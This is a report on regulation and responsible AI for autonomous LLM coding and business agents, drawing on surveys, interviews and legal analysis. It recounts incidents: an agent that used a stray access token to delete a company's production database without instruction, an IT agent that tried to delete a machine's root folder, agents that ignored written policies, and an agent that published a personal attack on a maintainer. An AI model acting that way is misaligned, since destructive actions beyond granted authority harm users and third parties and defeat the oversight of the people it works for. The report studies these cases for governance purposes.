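# Regulation and responsible AI for autonomous LLM agents in industry

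## How companies delegate tasks to AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that plans steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as databases, email, code or payment systems. Companies delegate tasks to these agents. A person or company sets the goal, and the agent chooses and carries out the steps, often with the company's own data and accounts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the common kinds. Customer-service agents look up orders and pay refunds, recruitment agents rank CVs and draft rejections, finance agents check invoices and trigger payments, and coding agents write software, test it and install it on test servers.

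Statutes on AI, data protection, finance and liability all affect this work, as does responsible AI, meaning an organisation's own practices for keeping its AI safe, fair, lawful and accountable, whether or not a law requires them. Much of the difficulty in applying them comes from how delegation works, which an accident at a small software company in April 2026 illustrates.

### The PocketOS deletion

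PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system kept separate from the live one. The next day, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

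The agent ran into a mismatch of login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do so, it used an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held both the production (live) database and the backups.

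On Saturday morning people came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and that Railway's chief executive confirmed it. Railway had kept separate disaster backups off-site.

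Crane and Railway give different accounts of the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied on Railway's behalf that narrower tokens did exist, but conceded that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Abdelwahab also acknowledged that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. Both accounts agree that nobody had told the agent to delete anything.

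Why the agent did so is harder to establish. Crane asked it for an explanation and received a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane and then the press quoted as a confession. The list is weak evidence of the agent's reasons. As Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a language model asked to explain its reasoning will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true. The request to Railway's API is better evidence, since both sides reproduce it. So is Crane's statement that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own both contained written rules against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

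A later Tom's Hardware report, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, describes a similar case involving an agent with access to a production server.

### From a goal to an action

An agent works in a loop. Someone writes a goal, and the language model generates a plan and then a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then generates the next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the software stops to ask a person for approval.

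At PocketOS, the agent was working on the staging task when it hit the credential error early on and changed its plan to deleting a volume. It then found the token in a search and sent the request to Railway. Each step makes some sense given the one before it. The loop did not require a person to review the plan after it changed, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only produces text. Had a chatbot suggested the deletion, somebody at PocketOS would have had to find a token, paste in the command and run it, and at each step could have noticed that it was the wrong volume. Reed and colleagues base their main distinction on this difference. When an AI system only analyses and presents information, a person still makes the final decision and responsibility stays where it was. They caution, however, that people who approve a machine's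 suggestions all day may begin to approve them without checking. An agent that needs a tired employee to approve every action may therefore differ less from an unsupervised one than it seems to.

Nannini and colleagues break the idea of an agent into five features:

- It splits a goal into sub-tasks and orders them.
- It calls external tools, which they regard as the critical difference from a language model on its own.
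- It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one.
- It changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or altering a database.
- It adjusts its plan in the light of results.

In this context, autonomy means that an agent can act without step-by-step approval. Agents range from those that need confirmation for every action to those that need none.

Reed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy that the word tends to conflate. The human user keeps goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, and gives the agent solution autonomy, the power to choose the means and change them as new information arrives. PocketOS never lost goal autonomy, because the agent was still, as far as anyone can tell, trying to complete the staging task and chose the deletion as a means of doing so. Headlines and a statement from Railway's chief executive used the word "rogue",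 which suggests that the agent had an aim of its own, but nothing in the published accounts supports that.

Regulation usually holds people responsible for what they control. A company that delegates a task to an agent keeps control of the aim but gives up much of its control over the steps, and a breach of the law may lie entirely in the steps. Employers have always delegated to staff in this way and answered for the result. Reed and colleagues accept the comparison up to a point, but they think agents are harder to predict than employees. Agents imitate causal reasoning, so they may confuse correlation with causation, and an agent bought from outside may take risks that its user would refuse. Abdelwahab adds, from Railway's experience, that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and can make the damage worse. Human administrators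 also make destructive mistakes, so the difference is probably one of degree, but it still matters when an agent can do serious damage in nine seconds.

### Who stands behind an agent

Several organisations have usually contributed to an agent before it handles anyone's data. The model developer trains the language model. The provider builds the agent and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The affected person is anyone affected by the agent's actions, such as a customer or a job applicant. The table applies these roles to PocketOS. The description of what each party typically knows is based on Reed and colleagues' account of the supply chain.

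| Role | At PocketOS | What it typically knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | The model's limits and known ways of failing, but not how others will use it | The model's training |
| Provider | The company behind Cursor | How it has adapted the model; often has less technical capacity than the developer | The agent's standing instructions, tools and built-in approval steps |
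| Deployer | PocketOS | Its own task and data and the cost of a failure, but often not the weaknesses further up the chain | Which tasks it delegates and which credentials the agent can reach |
| Affected person | Rental firms and their customers | Usually nothing about the agent | Usually nothing |

The legal literature uses the term "deployer" inconsistently. In the EU AI Act (2024), the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user". They use "deployer" for the intermediary company that adapts the model, a company the Act calls the "provider".

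One company can also be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds an agent for its own staff. The only outside party the bank can then ask about the model is the developer. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and found that 17 had written their own agent software around a bought-in or open model, without a ready-made framework. In their wider survey, 52% of the deployed agents mainly served the company's own employees.

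Railway fits none of the four roles. It did not train the model, build the agent or use it, and it was not a bystander who suffered the result. Yet Railway's design determined what the token could do and whether anyone could undo the deletion. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in such a chain sees the whole system, and that some risks come only from the way the parts combine. The PocketOS case supports this. A token in a forgotten file is a minor lapse as long as no software searches for it, and an API that deletes without asking for confirmation had served automated scripts for years, because a script does only what its author wrote. How the loss would be divided between these companies is a question for liability law.

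### Four kinds of rule

The rules these companies face differ in how binding they are. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and courts or public authorities can penalise a breach. Regulators issue guidance to explain how they interpret a statute. Guidance does not normally create new duties, but a company that departs from it takes a risk. A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body, which companies follow by choice unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. A voluntary framework is published advice on good practice that no law requires anyone to follow.

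When Nannini and colleagues surveyed European regulation in April 2026, the text of the AI Act was in place, but most of the standards meant to translate it into engineering terms were still working drafts, and the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Act does not define "agent", although its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover one. They conclude that an agent's legal obligations depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design hardly matters, since most agents share the same one, a language model that calls tools.

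### How common agents are, and how much freedom they get

Agents are now common at work, at least among people who write software. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals from late April 2026. Of these, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 37% used them daily, up from 14%. Half of the senior executives reported daily use. By industry, daily use was highest in financial technology (55%) and lowest in energy (17%).

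The size of that jump is uncertain because the earlier figure comes from Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey, which had different respondents. The share who used no AI assistance of any kind also rose, from 14% to 21%, which is hard to explain if the two groups were alike. The annual survey has its own bias. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part and mostly hear of the survey through Stack Overflow's own channels. Still, the next annual survey also points to a rise. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and the company's summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), puts the use of coding agents among AI users at 66%, slightly ahead of chatbots at 63%.

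The use of AI agents has spread faster than their autonomy. In the April survey, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run fully autonomously, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. In the annual survey, only 20% of those who develop with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the kind of system that PocketOS lost. When asked about trust, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Practitioners worry most about accuracy and security.

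Pan and colleagues describe in more detail how companies limit what their agents do. In addition to the 20 interviews, they surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 and narrowed the responses to 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Among the systems with data on this point, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has discretion only within each stage. Another investigates faults in running systems but has read-only access, and engineers make the repairs. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed path, in a sealed test environment with automatic checks on its output.

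Most of these agents had much less solution autonomy than the definition allows. The Cursor agent at PocketOS was among the more autonomous. Pan and colleagues found that teams restrict their agents on purpose because they cannot otherwise make them reliable enough, and suggest that human checks may remain as a deliberate design principle.

Pan and colleagues' figures describe 2025, and their sample leaned towards the Americas and the researchers' own professional networks. They advise against reading the numbers as fixed estimates. A later survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), found that 89% of teams with agents let them write data as well as read it, up from 52% a year before, although most still required a human in the loop. Writing includes overwriting and deleting, so a mistake can now do more damage than it did when agents mostly read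 data.

Another problem with all the survey figures on restraint is that they record what people believe about their own set-up. Crane had a leading model, written safety rules and a tool whose makers advertised protection against destructive commands. "I thought we were protected", Crane told ABC News. On 23 April, Crane could reasonably have said in a survey that PocketOS's agents were unable to make unapproved changes.

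## What practitioners worry about when agents act on their own

Practitioners, the people who build, deploy, secure or govern AI systems at work, deliberately restrict most of their agents. Surveys show how common these restrictions are, but not what people fear would happen without them. Interviews reveal more about those fears. The most detailed were done at IBM, where researchers asked developers what could go wrong with their own products and what they had done about it.

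### The IBM interviews

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different IBM product teams. All were building agents for other people to use, most often in customer support, IT and corporate services.

In a questionnaire, each developer described their product, chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight (including privacy, fairness and accountability), and rated the relevance of specific risks. In the hour-long interview that followed, they recalled recent team discussions of such risks, then ranked five of the risks they had rated as relevant and explained the order.

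The interview ended with a bow-tie analysis, a diagram of one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The developer then adds controls, measures that stop a cause from leading to the risk or make a consequence less severe. For the accident at PocketOS, the deleted database would go in the middle. An access token with too many permissions would be a cause, and the control would be to limit those permissions. Lost bookings would be a consequence, and the control would be an off-site backup.

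The table lists the risks that developers raised.

| Risk | Developers (of 35) | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 19 | The model gets something wrong, and harder goals give it more chances to |
| Untraceable actions | 16 | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or why |
| Leaks | 14 | The agent passes personal or confidential data to the wrong user or tool |
| Attacks on connected resources | 10 | Someone exploits the tools and data the agent relies on, or the agent itself damages them |
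| Policy violations | 8 | The agent breaks a rule about what it may do |
| Unclear accountability | 8 | Nobody can say who answers for an action |
| Poor reproducibility | 8 | The same request leads to different steps on different days |
| Compounding errors | 7 | One component's mistake feeds into the next |
| Compounding delay | 4 | Each added tool or check slows the product down |
| Unauthorised use | 3 | An attacker gains control of the agent |

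Unlike most software, agents can violate the policies they are given. Developers typically write these policies in plain language in the text that the model reads. The model usually follows them, but nothing forces it to. One developer concluded that such constraints are "not really constraints". The cybersecurity team flagged another developer's IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine.

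Developers disagreed about accountability. One saw the agent as an office worker's tool and thought a worker who gets bad results from it is to blame. Another thought it would be wrong to fire an employee for something the agent did. A third, whose product combined agents from several teams, found it hard to tell which team was responsible when an action failed.

These counts show how many developers brought up a risk, not how often it occurs or how much harm it does. The counts also depend on which principles the developers discussed, since each talked mainly about three of their own choosing. At most three of the 35 chose fairness, so the near absence of discrimination from the results is not evidence that the agents treat people fairly. All the developers worked for one company, which has its own AI ethics board, and all had already tried to reduce risks in their products, so they were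 probably more alert to risks than most developers. The three people who coded the transcripts were IBM employees at the time, although they developed the categories with co-authors from outside IBM.

Lee and colleagues note that the developers worried about leaking a client's data but rarely raised job losses or the amount of personal data an agent needs. In an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, jobs and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI.

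### How errors compound

Small errors matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because each step starts from the result of the one before. The usual way to show this is with a formula. Suppose a task needs $n$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$. The probability that all of them succeed is

$$p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a probability of $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, of completing a 50-step task without error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this probability drops below one half at 69 steps. One IBM developer set a minimum performance of 80% for an IT agent, saying that below this it would be "actively harming your system". If 80% were the success rate of a single step, the agent would complete ten steps without error only about 11% of the time.

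By the same formula, an agent's chance of success falls to 50% after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. That is about 7 steps for an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that an accuracy gain that looks trivial on a short test can let a model handle much longer tasks.

All these figures rest on the strong assumptions that every step is necessary and equally hard, that a failure at one step does not affect the next, and that nobody notices and repairs a mistake. The last assumption matters most because many agents can retry.

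Suppose that the software detects a fraction $c$ of failed steps and gives the agent one more attempt, which again succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of getting a step right rises from $p$ to

$$p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

With $p = 0.99$ and perfect detection, each step now succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.995. If the software detects only half of the failures, the task's probability of success falls to 0.78. How much retries help therefore depends on how reliably the software detects failures.

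Real retries are less effective than this because the failed attempt usually stays in the text that the model reads next, and whatever caused the failure may still be there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Retrying also can't undo some actions, such as deleting the wrong volume.

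However, errors do not always compound as fast as the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on single segments of work and then on chains of the same segments. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments, which would imply a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. The grading accounts for part of the gap, and real competence plausibly accounts for the rest. Under that grading, a chain can pass despite some intermediate mistakes as long as the final result and the checks it depends on are right.

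*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the idea that errors compound independently from step to step as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law. In its reading of the evidence, long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. This may be worse for a company than a steady rate of small errors, because a long series of good runs gives little warning of how bad a failure could be.

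### What the developers did about the risks

The developers ranked a risk higher when it threatened the product. Fourteen considered whether it would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how bad a failure would be in live use and 11 whether it could lead to trouble with regulators. They also tended to rank risks higher when nobody yet knew how to reduce them. Risks with no immediate business consequence could be left for later, and one developer ranked the danger of exploiting users' trust low because it was "much longer along the road map".

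Developers had to weigh even highly ranked risks against other demands on their time. Twenty-two said that controls added to engineering costs, and 15 said they had little ownership of some risks, because another team had built the component or because they saw the risk as someone else's job. In one case, another team's tool had a security flaw that the other team did not consider a priority. The developer's team could not fix the tool and had to work around it.

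The most common control, used by 15 developers, was to replace some of the agent's choices with fixed actions, responses or output formats. Fourteen had the agent's work checked, often by a second model, before relying on it. Thirteen showed users what the agent had done or which sources it had used, and 11 filtered the data going in or out. Nine controlled which data and tools the agent could reach. One of them prevented an agent from combining a confidential sales database with a web search, since the search would send the data outside the company. Seven required a person to approve or revise the agent's actions.

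Seventeen of the 35 practitioners distrusted some of these controls because they too run on language models. A validator agent, for example, reviews another agent's work, but it can give different verdicts on the same input and make much the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. One developer objected that "you're introducing another stochastic approach", meaning another component whose behaviour varies by chance.

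This distrust seems partly justified. A validator that catches half of the errors still improves the odds, as the arithmetic of retries shows, but two similar models reading the same text may well miss the same mistake, and then the second check adds little. A validator is also a poor way to enforce a rule that must never be broken. Ordinary software can enforce such a rule by blocking the action, whatever the model generates. The block on combining the sales database with web search is only this reliable if it is written in code. Developers worried that an access rule in the agent's instructions would be as easy to break as any other instruction.

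Human reviewers also catch only some of the errors agents make. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot between tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on the step-by-step logs that agents produce. People missed small but important errors in long logs. Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to rely on the agent too much.

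### Why safer often means less of an agent

The controls developers trusted most tended to take away what made the product an agent. One of the IBM developers had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries from users' questions. The agent could handle more kinds of questions, but its results were harder to repeat. By the time of the interview, the team had turned it into a predefined workflow. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the product useful. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one said. Lee and colleagues call this a tension between capability and risk control.

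The fixed task sequences that Pan and colleagues found outside IBM show the same pattern. They conclude that practitioners get reliability more from the design of the whole system than from better algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes such restrictions to the limits of current models. If that is right, better models should ease the tension.

Better accuracy would probably not remove practitioners' worry about agents acting on their own. A more accurate agent makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake can still do as much damage as the agent's access allows. Reviewers also get little practice in spotting failures when an agent succeeds nearly every time.

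Some controls avoid the trade-off. A backup that the agent cannot reach does not restrict its freedom, and neither does a way to undo its actions. Several IBM developers used one or the other. With a narrower token, the agent at PocketOS could still have solved its staging problem in any way that did not involve deleting volumes. These measures have gaps, since two developers pointed out that some actions cannot be undone. An email to a customer is one example. Still, the trade-off seems milder when teams limit the damage a bad decision can do than when they try to make the agent's decisions safe.

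### Agent sprawl and inherited permissions

The IBM developers each talked about a product they knew well. People who oversee AI across a large company may have thousands of agents to worry about, many built by colleagues they have never met. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and domain experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and added a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so stands to benefit from their conclusion that companies need tools to track and document agents.

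The first worry is agent sprawl. Low-code tools let employees who cannot program build their own agents, and some companies have ended up with thousands. Many of these agents duplicate each other or use up computing resources, and nobody monitors them. When one fails, it may have no clear owner.

Inherited permissions make sprawl more dangerous. An agent usually runs under its creator's account, with all of that person's access. A governance professional in healthcare gave an example involving protected health information (PHI), the American legal term for identifiable patient data. An employee who may see PHI creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who may not. When the colleague asks the agent a question, it looks up the answer with its creator's access. "Now I get access to the PHI by using that agent," the practitioner said. This happens without a break-in, because the records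 system checks only the creator's account and cannot detect who is asking the agent. An attacker who takes over such an agent gains access to everything its creator can reach.

This problem has a fairly direct remedy, at least for data. Some of the IBM developers gave their agents the current user's permissions, so an agent could not fetch anything its user was not allowed to see.

Chains of agents are harder to control. A company's agent may call on another firm's agent, which may have its own connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. The company's data could then reach a fourth or fifth party that it never approved. Practitioners also feared that someone could manipulate an agent deep in the chain without the first user noticing, and that changing one agent could affect others in ways nobody foresaw.

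The practitioners' first request, which nearly all of them supported, was for an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted an agent card for each entry, based on the model cards that developers publish to describe a model. The card would name the agent's owner and developer and describe its autonomy, its inputs and outputs, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. It would also include evidence that the agent has only the access its task needs (least privilege). Other requests were for maps of how agents depend on one another and a "kill switch" to stop an agent that strays from its goal.

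Practitioners wanted audit trails to consult after something goes wrong, showing what an agent did, with which permissions and on whose authority. In the survey, 76.1% of executives rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave those ratings to automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, Elsayed and Jones report only that 40% chose "highly critical", so that figure cannot be compared with the other two, which also include "critical" ratings.

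The study describes its method in a single sentence and does not explain how Credo AI found the executives or worded the questions. The acknowledgements thank the company's own governance experts for insights that informed the findings, so some of the interviewees may have been colleagues. The health-records example still holds, because anyone who knows how the agent's permissions work can check the reasoning, but the survey percentages deserve more caution.

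The proposed documents may also achieve only so much on their own, because an agent card can list only the access that somebody knows about. If PocketOS had filled in a card by hand, it would probably have left out the forgotten token that its agent used. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating cards automatically from the platforms where agents run, which would help if the process also checked for stray credentials.

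Practitioners valued audit trails that record an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and called them a "gold-mine" for finding faults. But a model's account of its own reasoning, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession", is much weaker evidence than the record of its actions and permissions, which is solid.

### Worries at a greater distance

People who have not built agents describe the risks differently. Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, interviewed 22 business process specialists, who organise and automate the way work moves through a company. None had practical experience with this kind of agent, and only ten knew the term "agentic AI", so their answers are expectations based largely on older, rule-based automation.

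The process specialists expected agents to improve compliance, since software could monitor regulations and enforce standards automatically. The IBM developers might be less optimistic, because they had watched agents ignore their instructions. But the process specialists also worried about bias, excessive reliance on automation and job losses, which featured little in the IBM results. Perhaps people who run the process around an agent think about its effects on staff and customers, while the people who build it notice defects in the product. The two studies also asked different questions, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

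The two groups largely agree on autonomy. The process specialists would let an agent prepare data on its own but would limit its ability to change systems or message outsiders, and would give it more freedom as trust grew. They thought that the organisation deploying the agent, the developers and business leaders share responsibility for failures, but that the organisation is ultimately responsible. The sample was small and came mostly from multinationals, and two of the five authors work for SAP, which sells business software.

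Ackerman (2025), in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, surveyed 44 AI professionals who worked with large North American organisations. Of these, 86% thought their organisation's responsible AI framework needed improvement to deal with agents, and only 41% felt there was a clear understanding of how agents affected its policies. When asked which parts of the framework needed work, respondents were least likely to choose the process for consulting stakeholders.

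The 86% figure is hard to interpret. Ackerman recruited respondents through professional networks and LinkedIn for a two-week online survey, and about 60% worked in technology. Many confused agents with generative AI in general, even though the survey defined both terms, so some of them may have been expressing unease about chatbots.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines who is accountable for what an agent does. It draws on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews, 13 with technical experts, seven with legal experts and seven with people who study AI in its social setting. Both the papers and the interviews describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody can be held to account for it. Agents may make this worse by starting sub-agents, which can start others, until the chain grows faster than anyone can trace it. This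 last concern came up more in the papers (11 passages) than in the interviews (four).

The interviews contained 20 passages about people who build or run AI systems without knowing or without using the accountability standards for their work, a problem the papers did not mention. This suggests that writing more standards may not be enough, and Nguyen and colleagues also recommend spending on awareness and training.

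Their main example is an agent built with the open-source system OpenClaw. The agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it. Nguyen and colleagues checked the case for 20 conditions that undermine accountability and found 17.

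Nguyen and colleagues also argue that under some conditions accountability is unachievable, however hard people try. This is convincing where the agent itself is supposed to bear the blame, since software cannot be punished or feel remorse. It is less convincing as a general claim, because they accept that the law can make a person liable regardless of fault. Accountability is also much easier to establish for an agent that checks invoices for a known employer than for an anonymous one on the open internet, and they acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous system. They had collected the interviews for a broader project on AI accountability, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. Their counts refer to passages of text, so one talkative interviewee could account for several.

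### Which of these problems are new

Many of these complaints predate agents. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work. More than 120 reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 described the available guidance as too abstract to use. The IBM developers' remarks about deadlines, costs and other people's components fit this literature.

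The review also gives a reason to be wary of agent cards. Companies have become much better at documenting their AI systems since about 2023, but practitioners in several of the studies feared that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Earlier researchers had already described how accountability blurs when one company builds on another's model and neither can see what the other has done.

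The newer problems arise because the model's output now triggers actions. Lee and colleagues compared the developers' concerns with the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks. The atlas did not fully cover three of them: policy violations, compounding errors and compounding delay. The problem of inherited permissions is only partly new. Companies' software accounts have long had more access than they need, but an agent, unlike a script, can use that access in ways nobody planned, and a colleague can direct it with a one-sentence request.

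This division is provisional because most of the studies in the review concern older systems that predict outcomes, such as who will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues describe generative AI as substantially under-studied. A problem missing from the review might be new with agents, or researchers might not have looked for it. The evidence is also geographically narrow. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia.

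The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can stop an agent from letting others use its creator's permissions by changing how it checks access, but no technical control will give a developer more time or make another team fix its tool. Practitioners in the reviewed studies often obtained staff and money for such work by pointing to legal risk, sometimes before a law had taken effect. Managers seem to respond to the prospect of new law, though whether that justifies passing one is a separate question.

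## Arguments for and against new regulation of agents

People who call for regulation of agents may want different things. Some want new law, such as a statute that forbids certain agents or requires companies to test them. Others want regulators to explain how existing laws apply when an agent does the work. Many of the problems practitioners complain about require only better practice inside companies. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway extended its undo window without waiting for new law or guidance. A legislature could have required hosting companies to make deletions reversible, and a regulator could have stated who is responsible when an agent finds and uses a forgotten token.

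A survey in which practitioners call the rules unclear does not show that they want more rules, though it is easy to cite as if it did.

### What companies have asked governments for

In surveys such as Ackerman's, practitioners answer questions about their companies' own frameworks, but not about whether they want legislation. Organisations' replies to government consultations address that question more directly.

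In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on the security of AI agents (NIST, 2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies from model developers, banks, security firms, trade associations and universities. The most common position was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. NIST's own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), lists the roles that commenters saw for government, including implementation guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards.

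None of this shows that the commenters would oppose a statute. NIST had told them that their input would inform voluntary guidelines, so they had little reason to discuss legislation.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, issued a *Call for Views* inviting businesses to describe the regulatory challenges they faced with agents. According to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*, organisations preferred to avoid an Act of Parliament specifically about agents, but wanted more clarity about how current and forthcoming rules apply and how the regulators would coordinate.

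UK Finance, the banks' trade body, lists uncertainties about liability, definitions, human oversight and transparency in its *Response to call for views* (2025), but it cautioned against "premature agentic AI guidance" and asked for discussions with regulators. It also saw merit in making some payments rules more flexible. A large bank can work out its position in private meetings, but DRCF found that smaller organisations, start-ups and sole traders particularly needed guidance because they struggled to find their way through data protection rules.

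Companies responding to these consultations asked for clarity more than for new laws. The wording of the questions may have influenced the British result, since one asked where clarity was "most needed". The respondents were also mostly organisations that would bear the cost of a new law, or trade bodies representing them. Job applicants and customers rarely answer such consultations.

Security staff often ask for things that their own employers could provide. Noam Vander, head of information security at the software company Atera, told SecurityBrief UK that the answer to rogue AI was "better-defined autonomy, not less autonomy overall". The inventory of agents that governance practitioners wanted is similar, since a company can list its own agents without waiting for a regulator to act.

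### The case for new law

The argument for a statute rests on four premises:

1. An agent becomes riskier as its autonomy grows.
2. Companies deal first with the risks that threaten their own products.
3. Voluntary guidance binds nobody, so it does not correct this.
4. Uncertainty about who is responsible deters careful firms and leaves the field to careless ones.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on five levels by how much the language model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model picks between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

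Mitchell and colleagues then judged how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They found both gains and losses for some values, since a more autonomous agent can save its user more time. For privacy, safety and security, they found that the risk only grows. For example, an agent that can shop with its user's bank account can also empty it.

These judgements are based on research papers, marketing material and news reports, not on counts of accidents. The general direction is plausible, because a system that only produces text cannot delete a volume. But harm also depends on what a company uses the system for. A tool that only ranks CVs can do far more harm, even if a person sends every rejection, than an agent that rearranges test files without supervision. The British respondents seem to have had a similar point in mind when they asked for enforcement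 to target real-world impact and not the technology.

Autonomy and stakes both matter, and several American commenters wanted human oversight to increase with each. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no checkpoint. A statute based only on autonomy would cover an agent that tidies test files but not a tool that ranks CVs.

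The premise about companies' priorities is strongest when an agent harms people outside the company. A company loses money when an agent deletes its database, so it has a strong reason to prevent a repeat, but it may lose nothing when the agent wrongly rejects an applicant who never learns why. The market corrects some of this, since the NIST commenters widely agreed that security worries were holding back adoption, and a provider with a safer agent should therefore win customers. But that may not protect the applicant, who is not the provider's customer.

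Existing law also has some influence, since 11 of the 35 IBM developers considered possible trouble with regulators when ranking risks. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use this influence by writing rules that are practical to implement and reward real accountability over procedure. If a law mainly requires documents, companies would probably produce them without becoming much more accountable.

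Voluntary guidance can leave companies little practical choice about following it. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. This argument is strong for companies that sell to government or need insurance, but weaker for a small firm that does neither. A negligence case also helps only after somebody has suffered harm, found the cause and been able to sue.

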